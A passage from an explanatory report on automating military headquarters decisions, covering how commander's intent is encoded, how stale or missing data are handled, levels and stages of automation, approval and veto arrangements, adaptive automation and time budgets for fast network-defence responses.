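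*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger weakness. Adding a single sentence of restriction to standard planning puzzles, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, consistently halved performance across four models and four formal languages. The sentence might change the starting position, the goal, the permitted actions or the conditions that must hold throughout. A military example might be "no more than two trucks on the bridge at once". Newer models may lose less performance, but the result is a reason to test translation with the awkward restrictions of a real order.

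A wrong translation also does more damage than a wrong order, because the error carries into every order until the plan next changes. An officer can check the four entries for the crossing in a couple of minutes and should do so before the program uses them.

### What the entries leave out

Suppose the second brigade reports its last unit across at 18:00, and the enemy counterattacks at 18:30. By then, the trigger has already ended the crossing's priority. An officer who understood the purpose would keep the shells moving because the brigade still has to hold the far bank. The staff could add a condition for counterattacks, but they cannot list every event that would matter to the purpose.

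Other knowledge never enters the system because nobody thinks of it as data. A driver may know that the eastern road floods after rain, and a supply sergeant may know that one battery always rounds its count up. The commander's intent also includes an attitude to risk. *The Currency of Mission Command*, an essay from CIMSEC, a US centre for maritime security, describes intent as the commander's opportunity to discuss risk appetite. A limit of 200 shells conveys only a little of that discussion.

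When a constraint is written into a program, the reason for it is also lost. The ban on narrow roads exists because large vehicles need room to manoeuvre. An officer who knows this can judge whether a stuck vehicle is a smaller danger than guns being unable to fire, but the program has only the road's width. Recording the reason beside the constraint, with the name of the officer who may waive it, lets people still make some of these judgements.

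Hepworth and colleagues describe commander's intent as limits on a machine's possible actions and future states. Drawing on earlier work, they answer "yes and no" when considering whether machines can meet this principle of mission command, because battlefield uncertainty obscures the context needed to understand the intent. Simple tasks translate well for machines, but broad missions contain implied actions that somebody must work out.

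Engineers have tried to encode more of the meaning. From around 2000 they developed Battle Management Language, a restricted way of writing orders and intent that computers can process without inferring meaning from context. Later projects use an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. The staff could use one to record that a battalion "supports" the crossing and that supporting battalions have priority. If they then reassigned the battalion, its priority would change automatically.

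Hepworth, Baxter and Abbass (2022) designed Onto4MAT, the Ontology for Generalised Multi-Agent Teaming, so that people and AI agents could share a representation of their surroundings and pass information in both directions. The ontology is general, but they illustrate it with swarm shepherding, in which a few agents steer a large group much as dogs steer sheep. This setting is far simpler than a headquarters, where several commanders' aims overlap. The shared terms let people and machines communicate, but they do not give the machine a person's understanding of why the group has to move.

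George Mason University's *Intent-based Networking for Distributed Command and Control (IBODC2)* is a project to combine an ontology of commander's intent with formal logic and a calculus of time intervals. Such a calculus can express relations like "before", "during" and "overlaps", which a program needs in order to handle a word like "until".

Whoever defines a system's categories decides what people can record in it. If there is no category for shells that a supply point has promised to someone else, those shells will appear as available. In War on the Rocks, the head of a company that sells intelligence and wargaming services argues that the US military should not leave such definitions to the vendors of its command platforms, because doing so can lead to poorly informed decisions. He or she acknowledges that the company has an interest in defence contracts, but a headquarters can test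 the point on its own system by trying to record a shell as promised.

### Following a number to the decision

A battery's soldiers count 260 shells at 06:00. They will probably send the figure by radio or short text message, because a unit in the field seldom has the computer and connection needed to send a 60-line spreadsheet. The battalion staff add it to the other batteries' figures, compare the total with their forecast and pass it to the next headquarters, which does the same.

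A program needs a record like this to use a shell count safely: 260 shells of a named type, counted by hand by the battery at 06:00, received at 07:25, replacing the 02:00 count. The times of counting and arrival must be separate fields. Barron reports that platoons that run out of time to count sometimes send "No change", and a system with a single timestamp would show the old figure as new.

How old a count may be depends on how fast the stock is falling. If the staff can tolerate an error of *E* shells and the battalion fires *r* an hour, the oldest acceptable count is

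*E* ÷ *r* hours.

With a tolerance of 200 shells, a count stays accurate enough for five hours at 40 shells an hour, but for only an hour and forty minutes at 120. The program should therefore shorten the time limit when the rate of fire rises.

The staff also have to judge whether the figure is plausible. Barron's warning signs include a company that reports more fuel than its vehicles can hold, and one whose reported level falls from 100% to 15% with no activity to explain it. A program can flag both, but somebody must then call the company. If nobody does, and three battalions each request 5,000 gallons that they have no room for, four fuel trucks and eight soldiers make an unnecessary trip, not counting the extra trucks that the battalions send. Barron would accept a slightly late report if it is accurate.

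Each headquarters should confirm receipt of reports, and a sender who gets no confirmation should assume the report did not arrive and try another channel. When a correction comes in, the system should keep the earlier figure, mark it as replaced and find the draft orders that used it, because correcting the stock table does not correct a convoy order based on the old figure.

A confidence entry can show whether a number was counted by hand or estimated, but it cannot make an invented number reliable. *Dirty Data* (Callahan, Canchola and colleagues, 2026) examined Army records for 4,097 bulldozers and found obvious anomalies in about 62% of them, such as odometers that ran backwards. In a typical month of maintenance records, more than half the entries gave 0.1 or 0.2 hours of work, even for jobs that should take several hours. A few very high entries balanced the low ones, so the averages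 looked reasonable.

Callahan and colleagues blame incentives. The soldiers who enter the hours rarely use the data, the form is tedious, and commanders press for completed reports. They point to an experimental aviation maintenance platform that lets mechanics track their own training, fills in repeated entries and checks values as people type. They consider its data clean but give no before-and-after error rates. By the same reasoning, a battery will count its shells more carefully if its soldiers can see that an accurate count brings the right delivery.

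### When the answer is "unknown"

Some data never leave the unit, such as the pilot qualifications that the scheduling program could not check. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that military organisations often treat such records as local administration, although a mission may depend on them.

The program needs three possible values for the qualification: yes, no and unknown. Suppose ten pilots are free, of whom four are qualified, two are not, and four have no entry. If the program treats a blank as "yes", it offers eight pilots, some of whom may be unable to fly the mission. If it treats a blank as "no", it leaves out the four with no entry, even though some may be qualified. It should instead offer the four qualified pilots and list the four unknowns separately with the squadron's contact details. Qualifications also lapse, so a "yes" needs an expiry date.

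Planners face many such questions at the last minute. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of whether extra fuel tanks are available to extend an aircraft's range. Nobody can connect every record that might answer them in advance, but a system can list the questions that planners had to answer by telephone. The most frequent ones show which record to connect next.

### What people need to see

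A program can process every field, while an officer may have a minute. US Army doctrine, which Barron quotes, calls it "useless" to give a commander numbers, percentages and colours without analysis and a recommendation. Joint Staff J7 similarly asks for context instead of isolated facts. An officer about to approve or stop an order needs a summary, a way to reach the source behind it, a note of what is missing and an account of what has changed since the last decision. For the crossing, the screen might read:

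"The second battalion will run out of shells at 18:40. An ordinary delivery would arrive at midnight. A hand count at noon found 800 shells in stock. The supply point has not confirmed its stock since 06:00. Expected fire has risen from 40 to 120 shells an hour since the last order."

The last sentence is the most likely to stop an officer from approving another routine order, but it would be easy to omit because a display of current values has no place for a previous one. A display can just as easily hide the fact that information is missing. A status chart that Joint Staff J7 reproduces guards against this by marking each condition as achieved, partially achieved, not achieved or not assessed. Without the "not assessed" value, somebody would have to colour an unchecked condition red or green.

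Displays influence judgement even when they recommend nothing. Suppose a full stock is 2,880 shells for each of two battalions. The second battalion has 800 shells and fires 120 an hour, while the third has 600 and fires 20 an hour.

| Battalion | Stock as a share of full | Time until empty |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 28% | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Third | 21% | 30 hours |

Ranking the battalions by percentage puts the third battalion at the top of the list, while ranking them by time puts the second there. Both lists use correct data, but a commander who looks only at the first line will start by thinking about a different battalion in each case, before the software has offered any options. If the software shows only battalions with complete reports, a unit that has lost its radio will not appear on the list, even though it may be in the most trouble.

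Filtering also affects who makes the decision. Joint Staff J7 warns that alerts about minor events can pull a senior commander into tactical matters, and that demanding information about decisions already delegated burdens subordinates and slows them down. These observations from headquarters don't measure how much a display changes decisions, but they support the precaution of showing the ranking rule beside the list, letting the reader change it, and stating how many units the filter has left out.

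### When the information fails

Four kinds of failure need different responses.

| Failure | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | The count is older than the rate of use allows, or the same figure keeps returning | Ask for a new count; meanwhile subtract expected use and label the result an estimate |
| Conflicting priorities | No plan meets every constraint, or small changes reverse the plan | Show which requirements clash and ask the commander to choose |
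| Inputs unlike the training data | The season, terrain or sensor differs from those in training, or staff correct the output more often | Return the task to people and test the software on local examples |
| Deliberate deception | An independent source disagrees, or one source's pattern changes suddenly | Hold actions that are hard to undo, check by another route and trace every order that used the source |

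A staff's list of the information it needs can go out of date, as can the information itself. *Critical Information for Informed Decision Making* (Salerno, 2025) describes an exercise in which the US 1st Armored Division planned to win by moving fast. A difficult river crossing slowed it down, the enemy established a defence, and the division changed to a slower method that relied on its artillery and aviation. But the staff did not revise the list of facts they needed about their own forces until a review halfway through the exercise. By then the list was directing attention to the wrong things. The revised list also had a gap, because the staff drew it up without the logistics officers at the rear headquarters. Recent timestamps on the data would not have revealed either problem, so a change of plan should itself prompt a review of the fields, weights and triggers.

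Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's example of unfamiliar inputs is image software trained on winter or European scenes and then used in a desert. Training on sharp pictures can cause the same problem if only blurred ones are available in combat. A headquarters can detect some of these differences without inspecting the software by recording the conditions in the training data and comparing them with current conditions.

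Deception is harder to detect, because a competent enemy will supply plausible figures with fresh timestamps. Two reports that a road is open offer little reassurance if both come from the same camera. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention "poisoned" data only briefly and propose no specific defence. Some false reports will get through, so it helps to limit what the program can do on the basis of a single report. For example, the staff could require a second, independent report before the program sends more than five trucks down a road.

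### How widely to share the data

Many of these checks need data that other units are reluctant to share. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that data owners worry that others will misread or misuse their records, or find mistakes in them. They consider these worries reasonable, but want the owners to help design the shared system instead of restricting access. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department's components to maintain catalogues of their data and how to access it, at every level of classification. Over the twenty years of similar directives before that, sharing of intelligence and unit locations improved considerably, but sharing of records on ammunition, trucks and pilots' qualifications made little progress.

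Security is a stronger objection than embarrassment over errors. An intruder who got into a single store listing the location of every shell, truck and qualified pilot would see where the force is weakest. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to filter what each user receives by classification and need, but they do not examine what would happen if someone broke into the store itself. Restricting access is also dangerous, because classification rules are one reason headquarters end up with conflicting copies of the target list.

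A unit can often share an answer without sharing the record behind it. The scheduling program needs only a yes or no for one task, the date of the last check, an expiry date and a telephone number, not the pilot's whole training file. The squadron can keep the file, correct its own mistakes and explain an odd case to a planner who calls. An intruder could still count the crews able to fly the mission, so a commander may decide that planners should keep checking a few rare qualifications by telephone.

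## Setting the human's part in each decision

Most automated decisions in a headquarters mix human and machine work. For example, software may prepare a schedule except for one fact, a pilot's qualification, which a planner checks by telephoning the squadron. Whoever automates a decision has to specify which parts people do, what they can change, and what happens when nobody responds.

### Ten levels of automation

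The best-known way to describe such a mixture is a scale from fully manual to fully automatic control. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set it out in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, where they reviewed how people control the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles from a distance. Hawley and colleagues reproduce a version that Sheridan published in 1992. Here is that version applied to an order for shells.

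| Level | What the program does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the staff do all the work |
| 2 | Lists every possible source and route |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Sends the suggested order if an officer approves |
| 6 | Sends it unless an officer vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Sends it, then always tells the officer |
| 8 | Sends it, and tells the officer only if asked |
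| 9 | Sends it, and tells the officer only if its programming calls for that |
| 10 | Sends it and takes no account of the officer |

The steps of the scale change different things. Between levels 2 and 4, the program narrows the officer's options. Moving from level 5 (approval before action) to level 6 (veto) leaves the options the same but changes what happens if the officer does nothing. Between levels 7 and 9, only the officer's knowledge of what has happened changes.

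A single number on the scale can therefore give a misleading picture of how much influence an officer has. An officer at level 5 who sees one draft and has a minute to read it may have less influence than an officer at level 6 who has half an hour and a good map. The scale also leaves out who counted the shells and who worked out when they would run out.

### Four settings for one supply request

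In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set the level of automation separately for each of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These stages closely match Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

Take the second battalion's request for 2,080 shells. A staff might divide the work as follows.

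| Stage | Automation | The program's part | The people's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | High | Collects stock counts, fire plans and road reports, and marks old figures | Soldiers count the shells; an officer calls any supply point that has not confirmed its stock |
| Analysing | High | Works out when the shells will run out and when each delivery could arrive | An officer checks that the rate of fire fits the day's operation |
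| Choosing | Low | Lists the sources and routes that would arrive in time | The officer picks the amount, source and route |
| Acting | High | Sends the order, books the trucks and warns the supply point | Transport staff deal with breakdowns and blocked roads |

The settings are largely independent. Here the program does nearly everything except choose, but a headquarters could instead have people analyse the situation and a program choose from their assessment. The staff can also change one setting without changing the others. For example, they could let the program pick the source and route on an ordinary day, but make that choice themselves on the day of the river crossing and still have the program collect the counts and book the trucks.

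Analysing and choosing can be hard to tell apart on a screen. A display that shows the second battalion running out of supplies at 18:40 is presenting analysis. If the display also lists the northern supply point first, in green, it comes close to recommending that point.

### Who does what under each arrangement

For the choice itself, most headquarters will want one of three arrangements: approval, veto, or action within operating limits followed by review.

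| | Approval | Veto | Action within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander, beforehand | Names an approving officer and a deputy | Sets the waiting time and names who may stop an order | Sets the limits, such as 2,500 shells a day from two supply points until Sunday |
| Program | Drafts the order and waits | Drafts it, gives notice, waits 30 minutes and sends it | Sends the order at once and records the reasons |
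| Officer | Agrees, changes or rejects | Stops or changes the order, or lets it go | Reads the record each evening and corrects the rule or the limits |
| If nobody responds | No shells move | The shells move | The shells have already moved |
| Likely failure | Trucks wait for an absent officer | An order leaves unread | A fault repeats until the next review |

The third arrangement still needs an officer, but the work shifts to before the program starts and after it has acted. Beforehand, the officer has to consider what the program could do wrong within its limits. Afterwards, the officer has to read the record soon enough to stop a fault from repeating. With a limit of 2,500 shells a day and a review every evening, a faulty program can misdirect at most 2,500 shells before anyone checks. If the review slips to every third day, the maximum rises to 7,500.

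If a program acts unless an officer vetoes the decision, it should be able to confirm that its notice reached someone, since the officer's silence could mean agreement or a broken screen. A headquarters can require the officer to acknowledge the notice, and have the program wait for approval if no acknowledgement arrives. That protects against an absent officer, though not against one who acknowledges every notice without reading it.

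### Workload, awareness and recovery

Leaving more to the program frees the officer for other work but gives the officer less reason to follow events, which matters when the program fails. Hawley and colleagues group the problems under loss of situation awareness and decay of skill. Situation awareness means noticing what is going on, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. An officer who has spent a month approving drafts may know the stock figure without thinking about what the guns will fire tomorrow, and may have forgotten how to write an order by hand.

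Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tested this trade-off in a meta-analysis that combined the results of 18 experiments published from 1990 onwards. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it had a higher level within a stage or extended to a later stage. Few experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties.

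They then calculated Kendall's tau, a number from −1 to +1 that measures how closely two rankings agree. With three degrees of automation, there are three pairs to compare. If the more automated condition does better in all three, tau is +1. If it does better in two and worse in one, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about +0.33.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
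| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation usually improved performance as long as the automation worked. The other results point in the expected direction but vary a good deal. Reported workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and showed no relation in four, and the average just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Awareness fell in five, rose in two and showed no relation in four. Tau does not measure the size of a change, so −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by a third.

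Six of the experiments compared systems that only analyse information with systems that also choose an action, and their results matter most for a headquarters. More automation went with better performance in normal conditions (average tau +0.68) but worse performance after a breakdown (−0.90). Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people keep track of a situation better when they have to choose the action themselves. They recommend that people keep some part in choosing and acting wherever recovery is a serious concern.

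That advice is sensible, but the figure of −0.90 is based on limited evidence, since only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. All but four of the 18 used students, and none gave people practice with failures beforehand, which might have helped them. The automation also failed completely, so participants had to take over the task. A supply program that fails is more likely to keep running and produce a plausible but wrong order based on last week's rate of fire. Nobody is then forced to take over, so the failure takes longer to notice, which adds to any difficulty in recovering.

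Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex work. They accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their experiments by reasonable criteria, but argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so designers should base their principles on observations of real settings. Their argument suggests that a headquarters should watch its own staff recover from a failure in an exercise before relying on a tau from a laboratory.

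More recent research has not settled the question. Vasta and Biondi's 2025 meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describes the earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found a poor level of workload with partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some recorded many more glances away from the road. Driving is a distant comparison for military logistics, since a driver may have seconds to take over and a logistics officer usually has hours. In 2025, papers on adaptive automation were still citing the 2014 analysis for the trade-off.

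### Changing the division with workload

If an officer needs help only at busy times, the program could take on more work then and give it back later, an approach called adaptive automation. Hawley and colleagues report Sheridan's distinction between sharing control, where a person and a computer handle different parts of a task at the same time, and trading control, where one takes over from the other. Adaptive automation mostly involves trading control, so designers have to decide when each handover should happen.

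An overloaded officer may not have time to ask for help, so the system may need another trigger for stepping in. De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, review the alternatives: a critical event, a drop in the operator's performance, bodily signs such as heart rate, and a model of how demanding the situation is. Each has a weakness. Bodily signs lag behind the workload, and they can show strain in someone who is coping well through extra effort. Laboratories often measure performance by giving people an extra artificial task, which is unsuitable for a busy ship's crew.

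De Greef and Arciszewski combine several signs to judge whether an operator is falling behind. In their design for a warship's command centre, the operator and the computer each keep their own assessment of every nearby ship and aircraft. The computer does this even when it has no authority to use its assessment. If the two sets of assessments increasingly differ and the operator answers alerts more slowly, the operator is probably falling behind. The number of ships and aircraft, and how many of them are hard to identify, are further signs.

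The computer can have one of four roles for each contact. It can hold its assessment ready in case the operator asks, point out where its assessment differs from the operator's, act and tell the operator, or act alone. When the operator is overloaded, the computer takes over some of the contacts, choosing those the operator can hand over with the least harm to their picture of events. A separate safeguard covers single oversights, such as an unidentified contact that has come within a set distance while the operator was busy elsewhere.

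To check their measure of demand, they gave 18 students three simulated scenarios with 9, 19 and 34 contacts, of which 1, 7 and 16 behaved in a hostile way. Every 100 seconds the students rated their workload from one to five, and the ratings rose significantly from each scenario to the next. Because the total number of contacts and the number of hostile ones rose together, the experiment cannot show which affected workload more.

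*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (De Greef and colleagues, 2010) reports a later trial in which eight naval officers worked in a realistic simulation of a command centre. Adaptive automation produced an overall efficiency effect of 60%, rising to 65% in the more complicated scenarios, against irregular opponents. The researchers found no negative side effects.

De Greef and Arciszewski describe what appears to be the same trial in more detail. Four warfare officers and four of their assistants, all from the Royal Netherlands Navy, spent a day learning the system and a second day on the scenarios, which lasted about 20 minutes each. Two involved conventional air and sea warfare, and two involved smuggling with a possible terrorist attack. The participants had to identify everything around the ship, steer it and direct a helicopter. They performed better in the adaptive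 mode than in the non-adaptive one but reported the same workload and trust in both. They may have used the help to get more done rather than to reduce their effort.

The 60% gain in efficiency was measured in a simulator, and we can infer little from it about how many staff a ship could do without. The trial also compared only two modes. A third, with the additional automation always on, would have shown how much of the gain came from adapting and how much from simply having more automation. Eight people are also too few to rule out side effects. If a problem affected one officer in ten, there would be a 43% chance that it affected none of the eight.

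The handover itself will probably add to the officer's workload. Research on switches between manual and automatic control has found that the operator's workload stays higher for a while after the switch. The officer has to work out what the program has taken over, what it has already done and what is still waiting. An adaptive system adds this work when the officer is busiest, because that is when it switches. An officer who did not expect the switch may also duplicate an order the program has just sent.

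Suppose each handover takes an officer four minutes, and the program saves the officer one minute for every supply request it handles. Handing the work over and back takes eight minutes, so the switch saves time only if the program handles more than eight requests in between. Setting separate thresholds for taking over and returning work helps prevent switches that are too short to save time. For example, the program could take over ordinary requests when 20 are waiting and return them only when the queue has fallen to five. It should also announce the change, list the requests it has taken and leave alone any that the officer has already opened.

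### Delegation by named plays

An officer can avoid much of the surprise by starting the change. In delegation by plays, the staff write named procedures in advance, and an officer calls one when it fits, as a quarterback calls a play in American football. Each name stands for a division of work that everyone has rehearsed.

A play called "crossing resupply" might contain these entries:

- Purpose: keep the guns at the crossing supplied.
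- To fill in when calling it: the battalions, the start time and the expected rate of fire.
- The program may: draft orders, reserve trucks and change routes among approved roads.
- The program must ask before: taking shells from another battalion or using the last third of the trucks.
- End: when the officer cancels it, or after six hours unless the officer renews it.

The officer changes a dozen settings by calling one play, and knows which ones. The program can still adjust details, such as the route, without further input. This resembles mission command, except that the program can act only on the part of the purpose that the staff wrote into the play.

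Plays take effort to prepare in advance, and they fit only situations that someone foresaw. An officer under pressure may call the nearest play even though its assumptions are wrong, for example when the eastern road has flooded. The blanks protect against this to some extent, because an officer who has to enter the expected rate of fire has to think about it. But too many blanks would turn the play back into an ordinary order form.

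### The dispute over levels

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, told the US Defense Department to stop using levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, calls them "not particularly helpful" to designers, after a review of many department-funded studies.

The panel objected that levels direct attention to the computer, when success depends on how the computer and its operator work together. It also pointed out that one system can be at several levels at once, because it performs several functions and each may need a different amount of human involvement. The armed services had turned the levels into development plans, with each higher level as the next goal, although according to the panel Sheridan had meant them only as a vocabulary for describing the interaction between computer and operator at a given moment. Programs that pursued higher levels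 had produced brittle systems, which needed additional people to cover what the systems could not do when conditions changed.

Instead of using levels, the Defense Science Board proposed that designers ask how the work divides between people and computers at each rank, how that division changes during a mission, and what the automation makes worse as well as better. In the resupply case, they would look separately at the battalion's logistics officer, the transport headquarters and the commander, and at the hours before, during and after the crossing. They would also see that a schedule using every truck efficiently leaves none spare when the plan changes.

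Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the concept of stages and levels of automation, which he helped to develop. He argues that simplifying some parts of the trade-off model and elaborating others can answer some of the doubts about the concept's value in design. Levels are also convenient for people who write rules. *Automation* (2003), part of a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, includes a table of levels from high to low. An inspector can check a rule such as "no order above 2,500 shells leaves without approval", but a commander could hardly order a contractor to provide "good collaboration".

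*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University that gives its authors' own views, still uses levels. It sets out five, from assistive AI to highly autonomous systems, and lists for each the person's role, the likely effect on the person's thinking, the risk and the kind of involvement required. With assistive AI, people must actively check the output. At the middle level, where the machine carries out limited tasks under supervision, the organisation must enforce points of intervention and regular reviews. At the highest levels, people exercise their judgement before the machine acts, through design, testing and doctrine.

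This partly answers the Defense Science Board's complaint, since every level describes what the person must do. Annett and Giordano also let the level change with the mission and the risk. Their model, Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm), adds compulsory human checkpoints when a situation escalates past a set threshold, outputs people can understand, and decision records others can audit. They argue that danger comes more from weak human involvement than from autonomy itself. The essay reports no test of the model and gives no thresholds, so a headquarters that adopted it would still have to decide when a supply order counts as an escalation.

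Much of the disagreement goes away if people apply a level of automation to one stage of one decision for a set period. "Level 5 for choosing a supply point, until Sunday" is a clearer instruction than "a level 5 logistics system", which doesn't specify the decision, the stage or the period.

### When the human is there in name only

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that writers and sellers use "human in the loop" to make AI systems sound safe, much as companies use green language to sound environmentally responsible. They trace the phrase to remote control, where a machine's sensors send information to a person, who sends instructions back. In their view, most decision systems have no such loop, because the outcome does not routinely return to the sources of the information.

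This part of the argument fits military supply less well. The battalion's next stock report does show whether the shells arrived. But the officer who approved the order may never see that report, and so may learn nothing from approving a bad order.

Their main complaint holds without the metaphor. They want to know who is involved, what that person can see, when the person can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect. If nobody can show an effect, they consider the claim of human involvement probable humanwashing. The law can encourage this practice. Wilson and colleagues note that certain rights under the EU's data protection rules apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation benefits from adding a person, even one who does little.

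A conscientious reviewer may not improve the result. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. Working together also reduced performance when the AI was better than the person and improved it when the person was better. An officer who changes the drafts of a more accurate program may therefore make them worse, unless the officer has information the program lacks, such as the new time of the crossing.

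A headquarters can estimate whether approval is worth having. Let *e* be the share of the program's orders that are wrong, *d* the share of those that the officer catches in time, and *C* the harm from a wrong order. Let *f* be the share of correct orders that the officer spoils, *K* the harm from spoiling one, and *D* the harm from the delay. Approval helps when

*e* × *d* × *C* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *K* + *D*.

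In an invented example, 4% of orders are wrong, and each wrong order does 1,000 units of harm. The approving officer spoils 1% of the correct orders, which does 300 units of harm each time, and the delay does another 5 units of harm per order. The approval step therefore does about 8 units of harm per order. An officer who catches half the wrong orders prevents 20 units per order, so approval is worthwhile. One who catches 5% prevents only 2, and the headquarters would do better without the step. Approval breaks even when the officer catches about 20% of the wrong orders.

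The headquarters could remove the step, or it could raise *d* by giving the officer the missing information, more time or the authority to choose another supply point. The formula leaves out a further harm of nominal approval, which is that everyone else may check less carefully because they believe the officer has already checked.

### Choosing an arrangement

A staff can settle the human's part in a decision by working through these steps.

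1. Split the decision into gathering, analysing, choosing and acting. Automate gathering and analysing where the data are good enough, and consider choosing separately.
2. Compare the time available with the time a person needs to notice the draft, check it and reply, including at night. If the person cannot finish in time, approval will block the action, and a veto will exist only on paper.
3. Ask what it would take to undo the action. If that is quick and cheap, a veto or later review may be enough. If the action is hard to undo, start from approval.
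4. Look at the program's record in conditions like today's. If there is no such record, require approval until one exists, or have the program make drafts that nobody sends and compare them with what people decide.
5. Check the person's real power. The officer needs information beyond what the program used, a workable alternative, and the authority to choose it without having to justify every refusal.
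6. Write down what silence means, who takes over when the officer is away, and which events change the arrangement.

The steps can pull in different directions, as these cases show.

| Decision | Time | Undoing it | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an ordinary laptop that seems infected | Seconds | Reconnect it in a minute | Action within limits, with review the same day |
| Isolate the computer that holds the refuelling schedule | Seconds or minutes | The lost hour does not come back | The program blocks outside connections at once; an officer approves full isolation |
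| Routine resupply on a quiet day | Hours | Recall the convoy and lose the driving time | Veto, with 30 minutes' notice and an acknowledgement |
| Resupply on the day of the crossing | Hours, but too few for an ordinary delivery | Hard, once other guns go short | The program analyses; the commander chooses |
| Commit the last third of the trucks | Hours | Hard | Approval by the commander |

In the refuelling case, the need for speed is a reason to automate the decision, but the possible harm is a reason to require human approval. A smaller, easily reversed action gives a person time to decide about the larger one. Where no such action exists, people have to make the decision before the emergency by setting operating limits.

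The record should then show whether the arrangement works as the staff intended. Suppose an officer has approved 200 drafts in a row without changing one. If the program gets 4% of its orders wrong, about eight of those drafts were probably faulty, and the chance that none was is about 3 in 10,000. Either the program is better than the staff believed, in which case a veto might be enough, or the officer has stopped checking. Someone can find out which by comparing the 200 orders with what the guns then fired.

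## Preparing for responses faster than human review

A network defender may have less than a minute before malicious software spreads to the next computer, and an air-defence crew may have as little time after seeing an incoming missile. A headquarters can work out beforehand whether that leaves time for human review.

### A time budget

Let *T* be the time until the action becomes useless, *s* the time the machine takes to sense the problem, *t* the time it takes to transmit an alert, and *x* the time it takes to carry out the action. The time left for a person is

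*T* − (*s* + *t* + *x*).

Suppose malicious software on a laptop takes 40 seconds to reach the shared file store, after which isolating the laptop no longer helps. The monitoring program takes 10 seconds to detect the infection, 4 to alert an analyst and 8 to cut the laptop's connections. These steps take 22 seconds, which leaves 18 for the analyst to read the alert and decide. If the analyst needs 12, the laptop is isolated with 6 seconds to spare.

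If two laptops raise alerts at the same moment, the analyst finishes the first review after 12 seconds and the second after 24. That is six seconds too late to stop the second infection from spreading, even though the analyst made no mistake. A second analyst would solve the problem for two simultaneous alerts but not for three.

Six seconds is a small margin even for one alert. An analyst who is looking at another screen and takes seven seconds to notice the alert will finish a second late. The staff should time reviews from the moment an alert appears, include the night shift, and plan for slow reviews instead of the average one.

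### What to settle beforehand

If there is no time for human review, the staff can let the program isolate computers immediately, but they need to settle several things first. Each has a drawback, and in some cases the drawback is missed threats.

| Setting | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | Ordinary laptops only, until Sunday | An infected server waits for a person |
| Required certainty | Isolate when the probability of infection is above 20% | Infections that the program rates lower stay connected |
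| Cap on number and rate | Two a minute and 40 a day | A real outbreak can outrun the cap |
| Safe default | When unsure or at the cap, block outside connections only | The infection can still spread inside the network |
| Lost communications | Carry on for an hour, then use the default | An enemy who cuts the link weakens the defence |
| Stop command | A switch on a separate line that works within five seconds | Somebody may press it during a real attack |
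| Record | Inputs, probability, action, times and what the staff saw | Storage, reading time and a useful find for an intruder |

The required certainty depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a computer has an infection, *M* the harm from leaving an infected one connected, and *N* the harm from isolating a healthy one. Isolation does less harm on average when

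*p* > *N* ÷ (*M* + *N*).

With invented values of 2,000 for *M* and 500 for *N*, the threshold is 20%. For the computer that holds the refuelling schedule, *N* might be 8,000, which raises the threshold to 80%. The program would then leave that computer connected even when it estimated a 70% probability of infection. If its percentages are accurate, seven out of ten such cases are real infections. This may still be the better choice, but the commander should know about this consequence before agreeing to the figure.

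The formula treats each computer separately, but losing forty laptops at once can stop a headquarters from working, even if losing one is only a nuisance. The program therefore also needs a cap on how many laptops it can isolate per minute. If the staff take 15 minutes to notice a fault and stop the program, a cap of two a minute limits it to isolating 30 healthy laptops. Without a cap, a program that isolated one laptop a second would isolate 900. But in a real outbreak that infected ten laptops a minute, the capped program would have isolated only 30 of the 150 laptops infected after 15 minutes.

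A safe default is what the program does when it cannot decide. For a supply order, waiting is usually safe. In network defence, waiting lets the infection spread, and in air defence it may mean losing the ship. No default is safe in every case, so for each decision the staff have to choose the one that would do less harm if it were wrong.

If the program's authority ends as soon as it loses its link to headquarters, an enemy can switch off the defence by jamming the link. But if the authority never ends, the program will keep following old instructions when nobody can reach it.

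Planners should also allow time for a stop command, since someone has to notice the fault, decide to act and send the command before it takes effect. The command should travel over a connection that the program cannot cut, because a program that isolates computers might isolate the one the officer would use to stop it. It should also cancel any actions already queued.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

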